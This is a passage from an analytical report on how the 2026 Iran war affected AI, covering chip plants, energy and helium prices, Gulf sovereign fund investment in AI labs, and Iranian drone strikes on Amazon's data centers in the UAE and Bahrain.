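A third group of forecasters expected even a long war to do little harm to AI. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), an essay published on 10 April, two days after the ceasefire began, makes the fullest case for this view. Its author, Josh You, assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed for many more months despite the ceasefire. The essay deals mainly with chips and data centers, because the war was much less likely to disrupt AI's other inputs, such as labor and data. You expected some marginal damage to the industry but little effect on the worldwide buildout.

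### Five exposed components

The essay divides the supply of computing power into five components and rates each on the risk that a long war disrupts it and on its importance to AI.

| Component | How the war could disrupt it | Risk of disruption | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants in Asia | Energy and helium shortages | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the United States | Energy | Low | High |
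| Data centers in Europe and in Asia outside the Gulf | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Direct attacks and geopolitical risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Capital from Gulf states | Lost oil and gas revenue, more cautious investors | High | Medium to high |

The ratings are judgments, not calculations. Josh You knows the economics of AI computing but claims no expertise in war, oil or gas, and calls the essay's claims about those subjects tentative.

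The forecast depends most on the first row, Taiwan's chip plants. If they stopped for months, new data centers everywhere would stand empty, whatever happened to Gulf investment. American data centers get a low risk rating because US gas export terminals were already working at capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid up American gas prices. Gulf data centers get only a medium importance rating because Josh You doubts that the region would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers.

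### Outbidding everyone else

Asian chip plants run on imported fuel, but Josh You rates the risk to them as low because energy costs very little compared with what the chips sell for. TSMC spent less than 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity and keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit. Even if those shares were exactly 3% and 50%, the price of electricity would have to rise almost eighteenfold to wipe out the profit.

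A metal smelter that spends 30% of its revenue on electricity and keeps 10% as profit would lose all its profit if the price of electricity rose by one-third. When power runs short and the price climbs, the smelter closes first, and a chip plant can buy the electricity the smelter no longer uses.

A chipmaker can also pass on its costs. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays $10,000 to its suppliers, mainly TSMC, which spends about $5,000 to make it, so most of the price is margin that could absorb a higher energy bill. Josh You thinks power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the plants. By early April, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could raise the European price to almost four times its prewar level.

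The same reasoning applies to helium. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's supply, and the war cut off about a third. The remaining supply was more than twice what chipmakers needed, so they could get enough if other users went without. In past shortages, chipmakers outbid drug companies and medical imaging providers, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Richard Brook, a helium consultant, expected them to do so again, saying "they'll outbid anybody."

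But money cannot solve every shortage. In a severe power crisis, Taiwan and South Korea might ration electricity instead of selling it to the highest bidder. Josh You expects chip plants to get power before other businesses, and thinks Washington might make sure Taiwan gets enough gas. Both outcomes depend on political decisions, and high profit margins alone do not guarantee them. Transport can also fail. About 200 of the special containers used to carry helium were stranded in the Strait at the start of the war.

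Chipmakers also need many materials at once. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the South Korean government was monitoring 14 materials highly vulnerable to the war. It quoted a warning that losing a handful could destabilize the whole manufacturing process, because each stage depends on the one before. Nvidia's margins do not help if a small supplier with thin margins shuts down before its customers can support it.

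Helium was an early test of the principle. By late June the feared shortage had not reached chipmakers, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's gave much the same explanation as Josh You, that chipmakers' margins let them outbid nearly all other users. But chipmakers may not have needed to outbid many others, because they also had long-term contracts and because underground caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

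### Running a data center and deciding to build one

High energy prices threaten a finished data center much less than a planned one. Suppose a data center brings in $100 million a year in revenue. Its owner spends $20 million on electricity and other running costs, and $70 million on paying off the chips and the building. If more expensive power adds $15 million, total costs rise by 17% to $105 million, and an investor who foresaw this would not build. An owner who had already built would stay open, because closing would save only $35 million in running costs while losing $100 million in revenue, and the $70 million would still be due.

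Josh You thinks an energy crunch that raised total costs by 10% to 20% could kill some projects in Europe and Asia. Hyperscalers have lower margins than Nvidia or TSMC, and some smaller cloud companies reportedly had shaky finances already. The essay includes no estimate of how expensive power would have to become. According to its figures, a chip that rents for more than $15,000 a year uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at US prices. If the total cost is close to that rent, power would have to cost about two and a half times as much as normal to raise the total by 10%. A smaller percentage increase would be enough where electricity is already expensive.

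Developers would probably move some canceled projects elsewhere, perhaps to the United States, although sites with grid connections are scarce there too. Nvidia could lower its prices to keep customers, or growing demand could push up rents until doubtful projects became profitable again.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which Josh You wrote in May, estimated that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% so far that year. It named OpenAI's and Anthropic's demand for computing power as the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

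In the example above, if the rent were 30% higher, the project would bring in $130 million and cost $105 million, so it would be worth building after all. But the labs pay much of that rent, so they would bear part of the extra energy cost.

Other forecasters also expected the war to redirect investment more than reduce it. *AI capex cycle*, from the insurer Allianz, suggested that volatile energy prices might change what companies invest in rather than how much they spend. An April article from the World Economic Forum (2026) warned of a lasting slowdown in Gulf AI projects, as investors turned to places more secure and easier to insure.

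### The most exposed component

Gulf capital is the only component with a high risk rating. A long interruption of oil and gas exports would leave the region's funds with less to invest, and their managers might become more cautious. Managers who strongly believed in AI could sell other assets to keep investing in it, but Josh You considers that risky. As of 12 March, Saudi Arabia and the UAE said they had no plans to change their investment strategies.

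Josh You thinks losing Gulf investment could matter more than losing the Gulf's data centers. If the Gulf becomes too dangerous, a company can build in Texas instead, but only if someone still provides the capital. Energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States, and the local workforce is small, so AI companies may have chosen Gulf sites partly to win over investors there.

The essay therefore accepts Olson's premise that the war endangered Gulf money, but not that the AI buildout depended on it. Gulf funds invested tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion, much of it funded by hyperscalers' cash flow and the bond market. Josh You thought the companies most exposed in the near term were OpenAI and Anthropic, which were reportedly planning IPOs and might have been counting on billions from the Gulf.

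Anthropic's later borrowing suggests that other investors could replace some of the Gulf's money. In August Epoch AI described a $34.5 billion debt deal to buy chips that Anthropic would lease. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. However, loans are an imperfect substitute for Gulf investment in shares, because a borrower must make payments even in bad years.

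### A wider war or a recession

The forecast does not cover a dramatic escalation of the war or severe damage to the world economy. These are large exceptions, because the fragility view relies heavily on both. Josh You's argument counters Kedrosky's points about fuel and helium, but it applies much less to a credit crisis or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described a severe scenario in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) in which energy disruption continues into 2027, people lose confidence that inflation will stay under control, and credit tightens. The world economy then grows by only about 2% a year, which the IMF considers close to a recession. In a milder "adverse" scenario, growth falls to 2.5% in 2026 and oil averages $100 a barrel.

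Brent's monthly spot prices averaged about $103 a barrel from March through October, close to the adverse scenario, but growth held up much better. In October the IMF forecast 3.1% growth for 2026, about the same as in its most optimistic April scenario, according to Lawder (2026) in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. The IMF gave strong AI investment much of the credit for offsetting the energy shock.

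Countries that sell AI hardware gained the most. South Korea relies heavily on Middle Eastern energy, yet its economy grew at an annualized rate of 7.5% in the first quarter, compared with the 1.8% the IMF had projected, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). The four largest net exporters of AI hardware beat the IMF's projections by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short.

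The recession that might have hurt AI had therefore not arrived by October, partly because AI spending helped prevent it. Relying on that spending also makes the world economy more vulnerable if it falls while energy is expensive. In July, the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) listed a market correction, set off by doubts about AI's profitability, among the main risks to growth.

By May, the war had not led hyperscalers to cut back on AI spending. Their guidance that month still pointed to growth of around 70%, according to Epoch AI. Before the war, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had planned to spend about $635 billion in 2026, up 66% from $383 billion in 2025. Some analysts had expected energy prices to reduce AI spending directly. Otto of the financial data company S&P Global thought persistently high oil prices could force technology companies to revise their plans in the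 first half of the year and cause a "really meaningful correction" in share prices, according to The American Bazaar.

The May essay on computing power does not mention the war, although Josh You warned that the essay might soon be out of date. It forecasts that the world's supply of AI computing power will roughly triple again in 2026. None of the titles that Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* lists from late May to late August mentions the war either.

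For the United States, the risk table covers only energy and also leaves out a direct attack on data centers. On 30 November, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, by Stephen N R, reported that Iran was threatening American AI infrastructure and claiming that it could cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. A successful campaign against American data centers could do far more damage to AI than attacks on sites in the Gulf, because the United States has a disproportionate share of the world's AI data centers, but the threat doesn't prove that Iran can carry it out.

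## How much Gulf money was at stake, and did it keep coming?

All three groups of forecasters thought the war put Gulf investment at risk, but they disagreed about how much the AI industry needed it. The $2 trillion in Olson's column makes the risk look far larger than it was, because little of it clearly concerns AI. In 2026 the Gulf's state funds put roughly $3 billion a month into technology. In the first three months of the war they invested faster than their five-year average, although Qatar's fund slowed.

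### Where the $2 trillion came from

Olson's figure matches a total that the US government published in May 2025, when Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds $200 billion of new deals in the UAE to $600 billion from Saudi Arabia and $1.2 trillion from Qatar. The total does not include a larger Emirati plan from March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

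| Pledge | Total | Period | Main items named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion | None stated | Arms, $142 billion; technology in both countries, $80 billion; AI data centers and energy in the US, $20 billion |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion | None stated | Aircraft, $96 billion; US energy infrastructure, $8.5 billion; quantum technology, $1 billion |
| UAE, May 2025 | $200 billion | None stated | Oil and gas production, $60 billion; aircraft, $14.5 billion; an aluminum smelter, $4 billion |
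| UAE, March 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Ten years | AI infrastructure, chips, energy, biotechnology and manufacturing, with no breakdown |

The deals named in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Saudi Arabia add up to about $283 billion, less than half of the $600 billion. Half of that $283 billion is for American arms. Only one item is clearly Gulf money for AI in the United States, a $20 billion plan by the Saudi company DataVolt for data centers and energy infrastructure. DataVolt is also one of six companies in the $80 billion technology item, but the other five, including Google and Oracle, are American.

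Qatar's total is the largest and the vaguest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Qatar describes it as an "economic exchange" worth at least $1.2 trillion, which could include trade in both directions. The deals announced alongside it come to $243.5 billion, about a fifth of the total. Aircraft are the biggest item, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Why Trump's Gulf Tour Matters for Energy, AI, and Geopolitics*.

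The tour's most specific promise about AI has no dollar value. In an agreement with the United States, the UAE committed to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If the war leads to fewer data centers in the UAE, the country will also have to build or finance fewer in the United States.

Estimates of the Gulf's pledges vary widely. The research firm Oxford Economics finds just over $1 trillion of investment in the White House fact sheets, about half of the official total (Senussi, 2025, *Trump talks business on GCC tour, with a sprinkle of diplomacy*). The official total grew in November 2025, when Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to almost $1 trillion, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new agreements. That brings the three countries' pledges to nearly $2.4 trillion.

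The increase may explain why *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, gives a figure of roughly $2.5 trillion. CSIS describes the whole sum as commitments to technology linked to the United States, but the arms and airliners don't seem to fit that description. Epoch AI's April essay on the war cited $300 billion of Gulf investments in AI, about an eighth as much.

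A government can also leave a pledge in place for political reasons without paying much of it. AGBI's *UAE's $1.4trn US investment pledge is political positioning* (2025) quotes an analyst, Quilliam, who thought the exact number mattered less than the signal that the UAE preferred the United States to China, Russia and India. So the lack of a formal cancellation is weak evidence that the money is coming, and payments are better evidence.

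### From pledges to yearly spending

Spread evenly over ten years, the UAE's $1.4 trillion comes to $140 billion a year. Analysts expected American hyperscalers' capital expenditure to total $777 billion in 2026, so the UAE's annual amount would equal 18% of that. The sums that make up the $2 trillion don't share a common period. If the total also ran for ten years, it would come to $200 billion a year, or 26% of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending.

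Most of that would not go to AI. DataVolt's $20 billion is one-thirtieth of the original Saudi pledge. If the same share of the $2 trillion went to AI, the industry would receive about $7 billion a year, less than 1% of the hyperscalers' spending. Adding the whole $80 billion technology item raises the share to one-sixth and the yearly sum to $33 billion, or about 4% of that spending. The UAE probably meant to spend a larger share on AI than Saudi Arabia did, so these figures are only a rough guide.

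The funds' actual investment is closer to the higher of these two estimates. Most of the data come from Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks the deals of state-owned investors. It counted $66 billion that such investors worldwide, including public pension funds, put into AI and digitalization in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion*. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala supplied $12.9 billion of this, Kuwait's fund $6 billion and Qatar's $4 billion, together about a third of the total.

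Gulf funds invested about $29.3 billion in technology and digital infrastructure worldwide from January to October 2026, more than in the same months of 2025. The figure comes from *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026), an article in the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba. At that rate, they would invest $35 billion in the full year, or 4.5% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Some of the money went to technology other than AI.

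The comparison understates how much construction the money can support, because a fund's investment in a data center allows the project to borrow more. If a Gulf fund puts $2 billion into a $10 billion project and lenders supply the other $8 billion, the fund supports construction worth five times its investment. If all $35 billion went into projects like this, it could support $175 billion of construction. In practice, much of the Gulf's money bought shares in AI labs and other companies instead.

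Even so, the pledges were far larger than the funds' previous investments. The seven main Gulf funds invested $126 billion in 2025 across all industries and countries. The UAE alone would have to invest more than that in the United States every year to meet its ten-year pledge at an even pace. By 2023 the whole Middle East had accumulated only $50 billion of direct investment in the United States, according to AGBI, although Gulf funds also own hundreds of billions of dollars of American shares and bonds. The pledges would probably have fallen short in peacetime too, so a shortfall alone would not show that the war was to blame.

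### How a fund keeps investing when oil income falls

*Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026) reports that the Gulf's funds grew quickly after 2002, when rising oil prices left governments with large surpluses to invest. By 2007 the governments of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait were saving about 40% of their revenue on average.

A war can reverse this by lowering income and raising spending. In April the World Bank expected the Gulf's economic growth to slow from 4.4% in 2025 to 1.3% in 2026, and the economies of Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 5%, Semafor reported. Gulf officials estimated that the region could lose as much as $32 billion in tourism income.

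Diego López, who founded Global SWF, told Semafor that overseas investment would probably slow if the war dragged on. Governments might draw on the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) and Kuwait's fund to support their budgets, and other funds might have to rescue airlines or finance local arms manufacturers. López said the war could also increase investment, because funds with cash could buy assets cheaply, as Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had done during the pandemic.

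The funds did not need new oil income to keep investing, however, because they already owned so much. The National puts the assets of the Gulf's state funds at $5.7 trillion. One percent of that is $57 billion, more than the funds invested in the first half of 2026. A fund can reinvest dividends, sell some of its bonds or borrow against what it owns. Some of the wealth is hard to use this way, particularly at PIF, which has most of its money in Saudi companies and construction projects.

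The year before the war also shows that Gulf investment follows income only loosely. According to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets*, the seven largest Gulf funds invested over 40% more in 2025 than in 2024, although lower oil prices had reduced the region's surplus cash.

Abu Dhabi also raised money from outside investors. Its technology investor MGX raised $49 billion for a single AI fund, $4 billion above the target, according to Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported on 23 June that the fund had closed in the previous weeks. The money came from sovereign wealth funds in the region and from pension funds and other large institutions around the world. MGX had started about two years earlier, with Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners.

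A fund this large would have been hard to raise if investors had expected the war to ruin Abu Dhabi's AI plans, but they may have committed before February. The money from other Gulf funds is also not new to the region. Raising money from outsiders lets MGX keep investing at the same pace while the Emirati state pays less.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE also kept part of their oil income because their pipelines bypass the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar had no such route for its LNG, so its sovereign wealth fund had the most reason to slow its investments.

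### What the funds did after February

The first reports from the Gulf supported Olson's premise. Samaa TV's *Gulf states may review investment in US* cited a Financial Times report that three major Gulf economies were considering pulling investment out of the United States. On 18 March, about a week before Olson's column, DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) suggested that Gulf states might spend more closer to home.

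Early figures showed no slowdown. PIF, Mubadala and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) made almost $25 billion of new investments in the first quarter, about a third of it after the war began. From March to May, the five most active Gulf funds spent almost $26 billion. That was faster than their average pace over the five years before the war, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). The table shows how The National divides the spending between developed and emerging markets.

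| March–May 2026, $ billion | Developed markets | Emerging markets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF (Saudi Arabia) | 2.4 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 5.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| ADIA (Abu Dhabi) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| QIA (Qatar) | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| L'imad (Abu Dhabi) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| All five | 14.4 | 11.0 | 25.4 |

A single deal explains PIF's apparent turn away from the West. The fund paid $6 billion for Moonton Technology, a Chinese game developer, and made almost no other investments in emerging markets. Semafor reported that because of this deal, emerging markets received more investment than developed ones, but the fund-by-fund figures show developed markets ahead by more than $3 billion.

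Qatar's slowdown is the clearest sign that the war affected a fund. Its sovereign wealth fund, QIA, invested about $2 billion less per quarter than before, according to Global SWF. QIA spent about $3.5 billion from March to May, so its normal quarterly pace must have been around $5.5 billion, and the drop was more than a third. A drop is to be expected, since Qatar lost the most export income. But the amount is small for the AI industry, and QIA kept investing abroad.

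Global SWF counted $53.9 billion in 108 deals by Gulf funds in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reports that almost half went to the United States and 17% to China. By comparison, state investors from the whole Middle East and North Africa took the first nine months of 2025 to invest $56.3 billion, in 97 deals, according to Arab News' *Gulf funds lead global deals as MENA sovereign assets head to $8.8tn* (2025).

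The summer's renewed fighting did not slow Mubadala, the most active of the funds. According to *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026), it had invested $15.2 billion by the end of June and $26.2 billion by early October. It therefore invested $11 billion in about three months, up from an average of $7.6 billion a quarter in the first half. The article also gives Global SWF's forecast that Gulf funds would invest $136 billion in 2026, with nearly half still going to the United States.

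To reach that forecast total, the funds would have to invest $82 billion in the second half, 50% more than in the first. This is possible because a few very large deals can change a year's total. In 2025 PIF committed $36.2 billion, mostly to buy one company, the American game publisher Electronic Arts.

Some funds also appear likely to spend more at home. PIF's new five-year strategy, launched in April, concentrates on six areas, which include tourism, manufacturing, clean energy and the planned city of Neom, but not AI. Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s*, reports that about 80% of the fund's portfolio is now domestic. This shift began before the war, since Roll reports that 76% was already domestic in 2023.

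The war has had a clearer influence on L'imad, a new Abu Dhabi fund with about $300 billion in assets. It plans to invest billions in ports outside the Strait of Hormuz, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026). ADIA would find it harder to shift toward domestic investment, because its $1.1 trillion portfolio includes almost no UAE assets. Saudi money therefore looks less dependable for foreign AI companies than Abu Dhabi's, partly for reasons that have little to do with Iran.

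### What the totals leave out

Some of the money counted in 2026 reflects decisions from before the war. Anthropic's $30 billion round closed in February. Humain, a Saudi AI company that PIF backs, closed a $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's AI lab xAI the same month. Both deals fall within the record first half. Large deals often take months to complete, and an investor that has signed a contract may have to pay even if its circumstances change. A slowdown in new decisions could therefore take a year or more to appear in the totals.

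A single deal outside AI could also hide a decline. L'imad, PIF and QIA planned to put about $24 billion into Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Hancock reported in June that the takeover was due to close between July and September. If Global SWF counts the $24 billion in the second half, it would make up almost 30% of the $82 billion needed to meet the forecast.

It isn't always clear whether the money has been paid. *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026) describes the $53.9 billion as "committed", while Semafor describes it as invested. A commitment to a specific deal is much firmer than a pledge from one government to another, but the investor may still pay it in installments.

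The totals for past years are uncertain too. For 2025, Semafor gives $119 billion for the seven largest funds and Bloomberg gives $126 billion, although both use Global SWF's data. Semafor's growth rate implies that the seven funds invested less than $85 billion in 2024, but Roll gives more than $110 billion for only five of them. Martin calls the $136 billion forecast for 2026 the second-highest total on record, although it is higher than either figure for 2025. Global SWF may have revised its data or counted a different group of funds. These differences are so large that a change of a few billion dollars from one quarter to the next is weak evidence of a real change in investment.

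It is hard to know how much the funds would have invested without the war. AI labs raised far more money in 2026 than in earlier years, which gave every investor more to buy. Gulf funds might have invested even more in peacetime, so the war could have reduced their spending without causing a visible drop. The record rules out a collapse of Gulf investment through the autumn of 2026, but not a smaller loss.

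The best evidence on whether Gulf money kept coming is the new decisions investors made once they knew about the war. MGX chose to join Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, announced at the end of May, and in November it joined a $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. CSIS warned that Gulf governments might redirect money if they came to see their ties to Washington as a danger, but it thought this was unlikely with technology. The investments since then support that judgment.

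### Which AI companies rely on Gulf investors

xAI is the lab with the clearest dependence on Gulf money. Humain's $3 billion made up 15% of a $20 billion round, in which MGX also took part. Qatar's and Oman's state funds and the Saudi firm Kingdom Holding had invested in xAI in December 2024, according to Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*. The company merged with Musk's rocket maker SpaceX shortly after the February round, which gave it access to a much larger business and, after SpaceX's IPO in June, to the stock market.

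OpenAI and Anthropic probably depend less on the Gulf, because both have many other large investors. MGX had invested in OpenAI several times before it co-led the March round. It is also a founding partner in Stargate, OpenAI's program to build data centers with SoftBank and Oracle. MGX already owned Anthropic shares when it co-led the February round, and it bought more in the company's IPO in November.

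Hyperscalers relied on the Gulf much less. Amazon's March bond sale, reported by The Information, raised almost as much as all the Gulf's state funds invested worldwide in six months. Some data center developers depend more on Gulf money. MGX and its partners bought the American operator Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX also belongs to a $30 billion infrastructure partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia.

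A sudden halt in Gulf investment would therefore have hurt the labs and these developers before it hurt Amazon or Microsoft, the reverse of what the split forecast assumes. The limited-effect view fits the evidence better so far. But it has not been tested against a large loss of Gulf money, because the money kept coming and nobody had to replace much of it.

Gulf funds also had few alternatives to the leading American AI labs. Semafor argued in April that they would not move tens of billions of dollars to foreign competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic because there were none. MGX has one large European project, a plan to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French lab Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. But most of its best-known holdings are American, and it has large paper profits on them.

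The gain on Anthropic shows how profitable Gulf investments in AI could be. Anthropic's February funding round valued it at $380 billion, and its May round valued it at $965 billion. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, MGX told Bloomberg that its stake was worth about $20 billion more than it had paid, based on the closing price on 19 November. That gain is more than two-thirds of what Gulf funds invested in technology from January to October.

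MGX cannot spend this gain unless it sells shares or borrows against them, and the gain's size changes with the share price. The gain gives Abu Dhabi a reason to keep investing in AI even if its oil income falls. But it also ties the emirate's wealth to the AI boom, so if AI shares crashed, MGX would lose money just as the labs needed new investors. People who hold the fragility view warn about this kind of linked failure.

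## Can data centers be built and run in the Gulf under attack?

Iranian drones disabled three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in the first three days of the war. By mid-November, Amazon had still not restored normal service in either country. The Gulf's larger AI projects continued anyway. The UAE kept building the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, although it may spread the rest over several sites and put some of it underground. Companies can evidently build data centers in the Gulf during a war, but keeping them running is harder because a single drone can close a building for months.

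### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into regions. Each region contains several availability zones, which are separate sites that back each other up in case of a fire or a power cut. The UAE region had three availability zones.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck one of the UAE zones and started a fire, according to AWS's service log (2026). Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts the attack before dawn, perhaps because the AWS log gives the time as 4:30 a.m. Pacific time.

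At first the backup system worked. Amazon said customers running applications in several zones were unaffected. Its main storage service, S3, which can survive the loss of any one zone, kept running normally. About 17 hours after the first strike, a second UAE zone lost power. S3 and the database service DynamoDB then began to fail, and customers could no longer start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. Within minutes, a zone in Bahrain lost power too. Fortune (2026) reported that the drone there had only landed near the building.

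Customers had most of a day between the two UAE losses to copy their data abroad, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the losses as simultaneous. Many had little reason to hurry, because Amazon was still calling the first failure a localized power issue and for most of that day mainly advised customers to use the other two zones. It first mentioned drone strikes almost 36 hours after the first one, when it reported structural damage at the sites and water damage from the firefighting.

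The failures disrupted banking, payments and consumer services in a region of 50 million people, according to CSIS. Amazon's estimated repair time grew from hours to months, and in September the company gave up on some of the equipment.

| 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First zone down; Amazon expects recovery within hours | – |
| 2 March | Second zone down; repairs to take "at least a day" | One zone down; repairs to take "at least a day" |
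| 30 April | Region cannot reliably run customers' applications; repairs to take several months | Whole region unavailable; repairs to take several months |
| 15 September | Amazon cannot recover what customers kept only in the first zone | Amazon cannot recover what customers kept only in the region |

Amazon's Bahrain region kept running after the first attack but failed later. On 24 March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cited a Reuters report that drone activity had disrupted the region for the second time that month. Amazon says the region lost a second zone in April, by which time most customers had followed its advice to move elsewhere.

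Those who stayed had few options. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS for other businesses, told customers that they could not move their work out of Bahrain or restore it from backups there. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* gave no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain.

Amazon's UAE region still had one working zone in March, but by September Amazon listed that zone as affected too. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services at the end of April. Amazon's log listed more than 130 in mid-November, probably because the list had become more complete. The listed services include Bedrock, which customers use to access AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to train their own.

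Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and promised news within months, but for Bahrain it promised only long-term commitment and an update in early 2027. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported the announcement on 16 September, six months after the first strikes.

Availability zones protect well against accidents, because separate buildings rarely catch fire on the same day, but much less against an enemy, who can attack several buildings and return to hit those still standing. Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. A copy of the data in another country would have been safe, but Amazon leaves it to customers to make one, and some must keep their data within national borders.

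### What Amazon lost

The strikes cost Amazon little. Amazon's first-quarter financial report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), includes charges for the damaged data centers under "other operating expense", which totaled $447 million, up from $308 million a year earlier. That line also covers other write-downs, and Amazon does not say how much of the total came from the drone strikes. If the other items did not change, the damage accounts for about $139 million. Even the full $447 million is less than Amazon's average daily capital expenditure that quarter.

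The quarter ended on 31 March, before Bahrain lost its second zone and long before Amazon gave up on the first UAE zone, so later reports may include further charges.

Amazon also lost some revenue. An AWS spokesperson told CSO that the company waived all usage charges in the UAE region for March, and on 30 April Amazon announced that it had suspended billing in both regions. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* takes its figure of $150 million in customer credits from Forbes. That is 0.4% of AWS's first-quarter revenue, which grew 28% from a year earlier.

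The owner of the buildings bore these losses, as the split forecast implies, but they are too small to matter to Amazon, which committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The loss figures also leave out what customers lost, including unrecoverable data.

A dedicated AI site would be a more expensive target. The first phase of the UAE's campus is expected to cost $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, and chips usually account for most of the cost of such a project. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the first phase would cost about $3 billion, almost seven times Amazon's total of $447 million.

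### Why Iran aims at data centers

After the March strikes, Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. The list included facilities of AWS, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and the data analysis company Palantir, which Iran described as legitimate military infrastructure. The Emirati AI company G42, which leads the UAE's campus project, was one of only two non-American firms on the list, according to Responsible Statecraft.

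Iran's justification has some basis. The US military used Anthropic's model Claude to make intelligence assessments and identify targets in the war, and Claude runs on AWS. CSIS and Responsible Statecraft both conclude that the same cloud hosted Gulf banks and processed targeting data. That may be true of AWS as a whole, but AWS has data centers on several continents, so it does not show that the damaged buildings did any military work.

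Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, expects such disputes to become common. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026), he argues that a data center that trains military AI or runs a command system is neither purely civilian nor clearly military, and that the laws of war have not settled how to treat it. Keeping military work out of a company's Gulf sites would make them safer only if Iran chose targets by their use, and its list suggests that it chose them by their owner.

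In April Iran's armed forces threatened the UAE's AI campus in a video that showed a map of what they said was the construction site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The site is near Al Dhafra, an air base outside Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked during the war.

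### Stargate UAE and its redesign

The UAE announced the campus during Trump's visit in May 2025. The original plan called for 5 gigawatts of data centers on a 26-square-kilometer site, which would have made it one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

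The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in it. Construction began in 2025. As of September 2026, the first 200 megawatts were due to start running before the end of the year.

Emirati officials began to review the plans soon after Iran's first attacks, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said the single campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase is to continue at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attacks.

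The officials are considering several kinds of protection:

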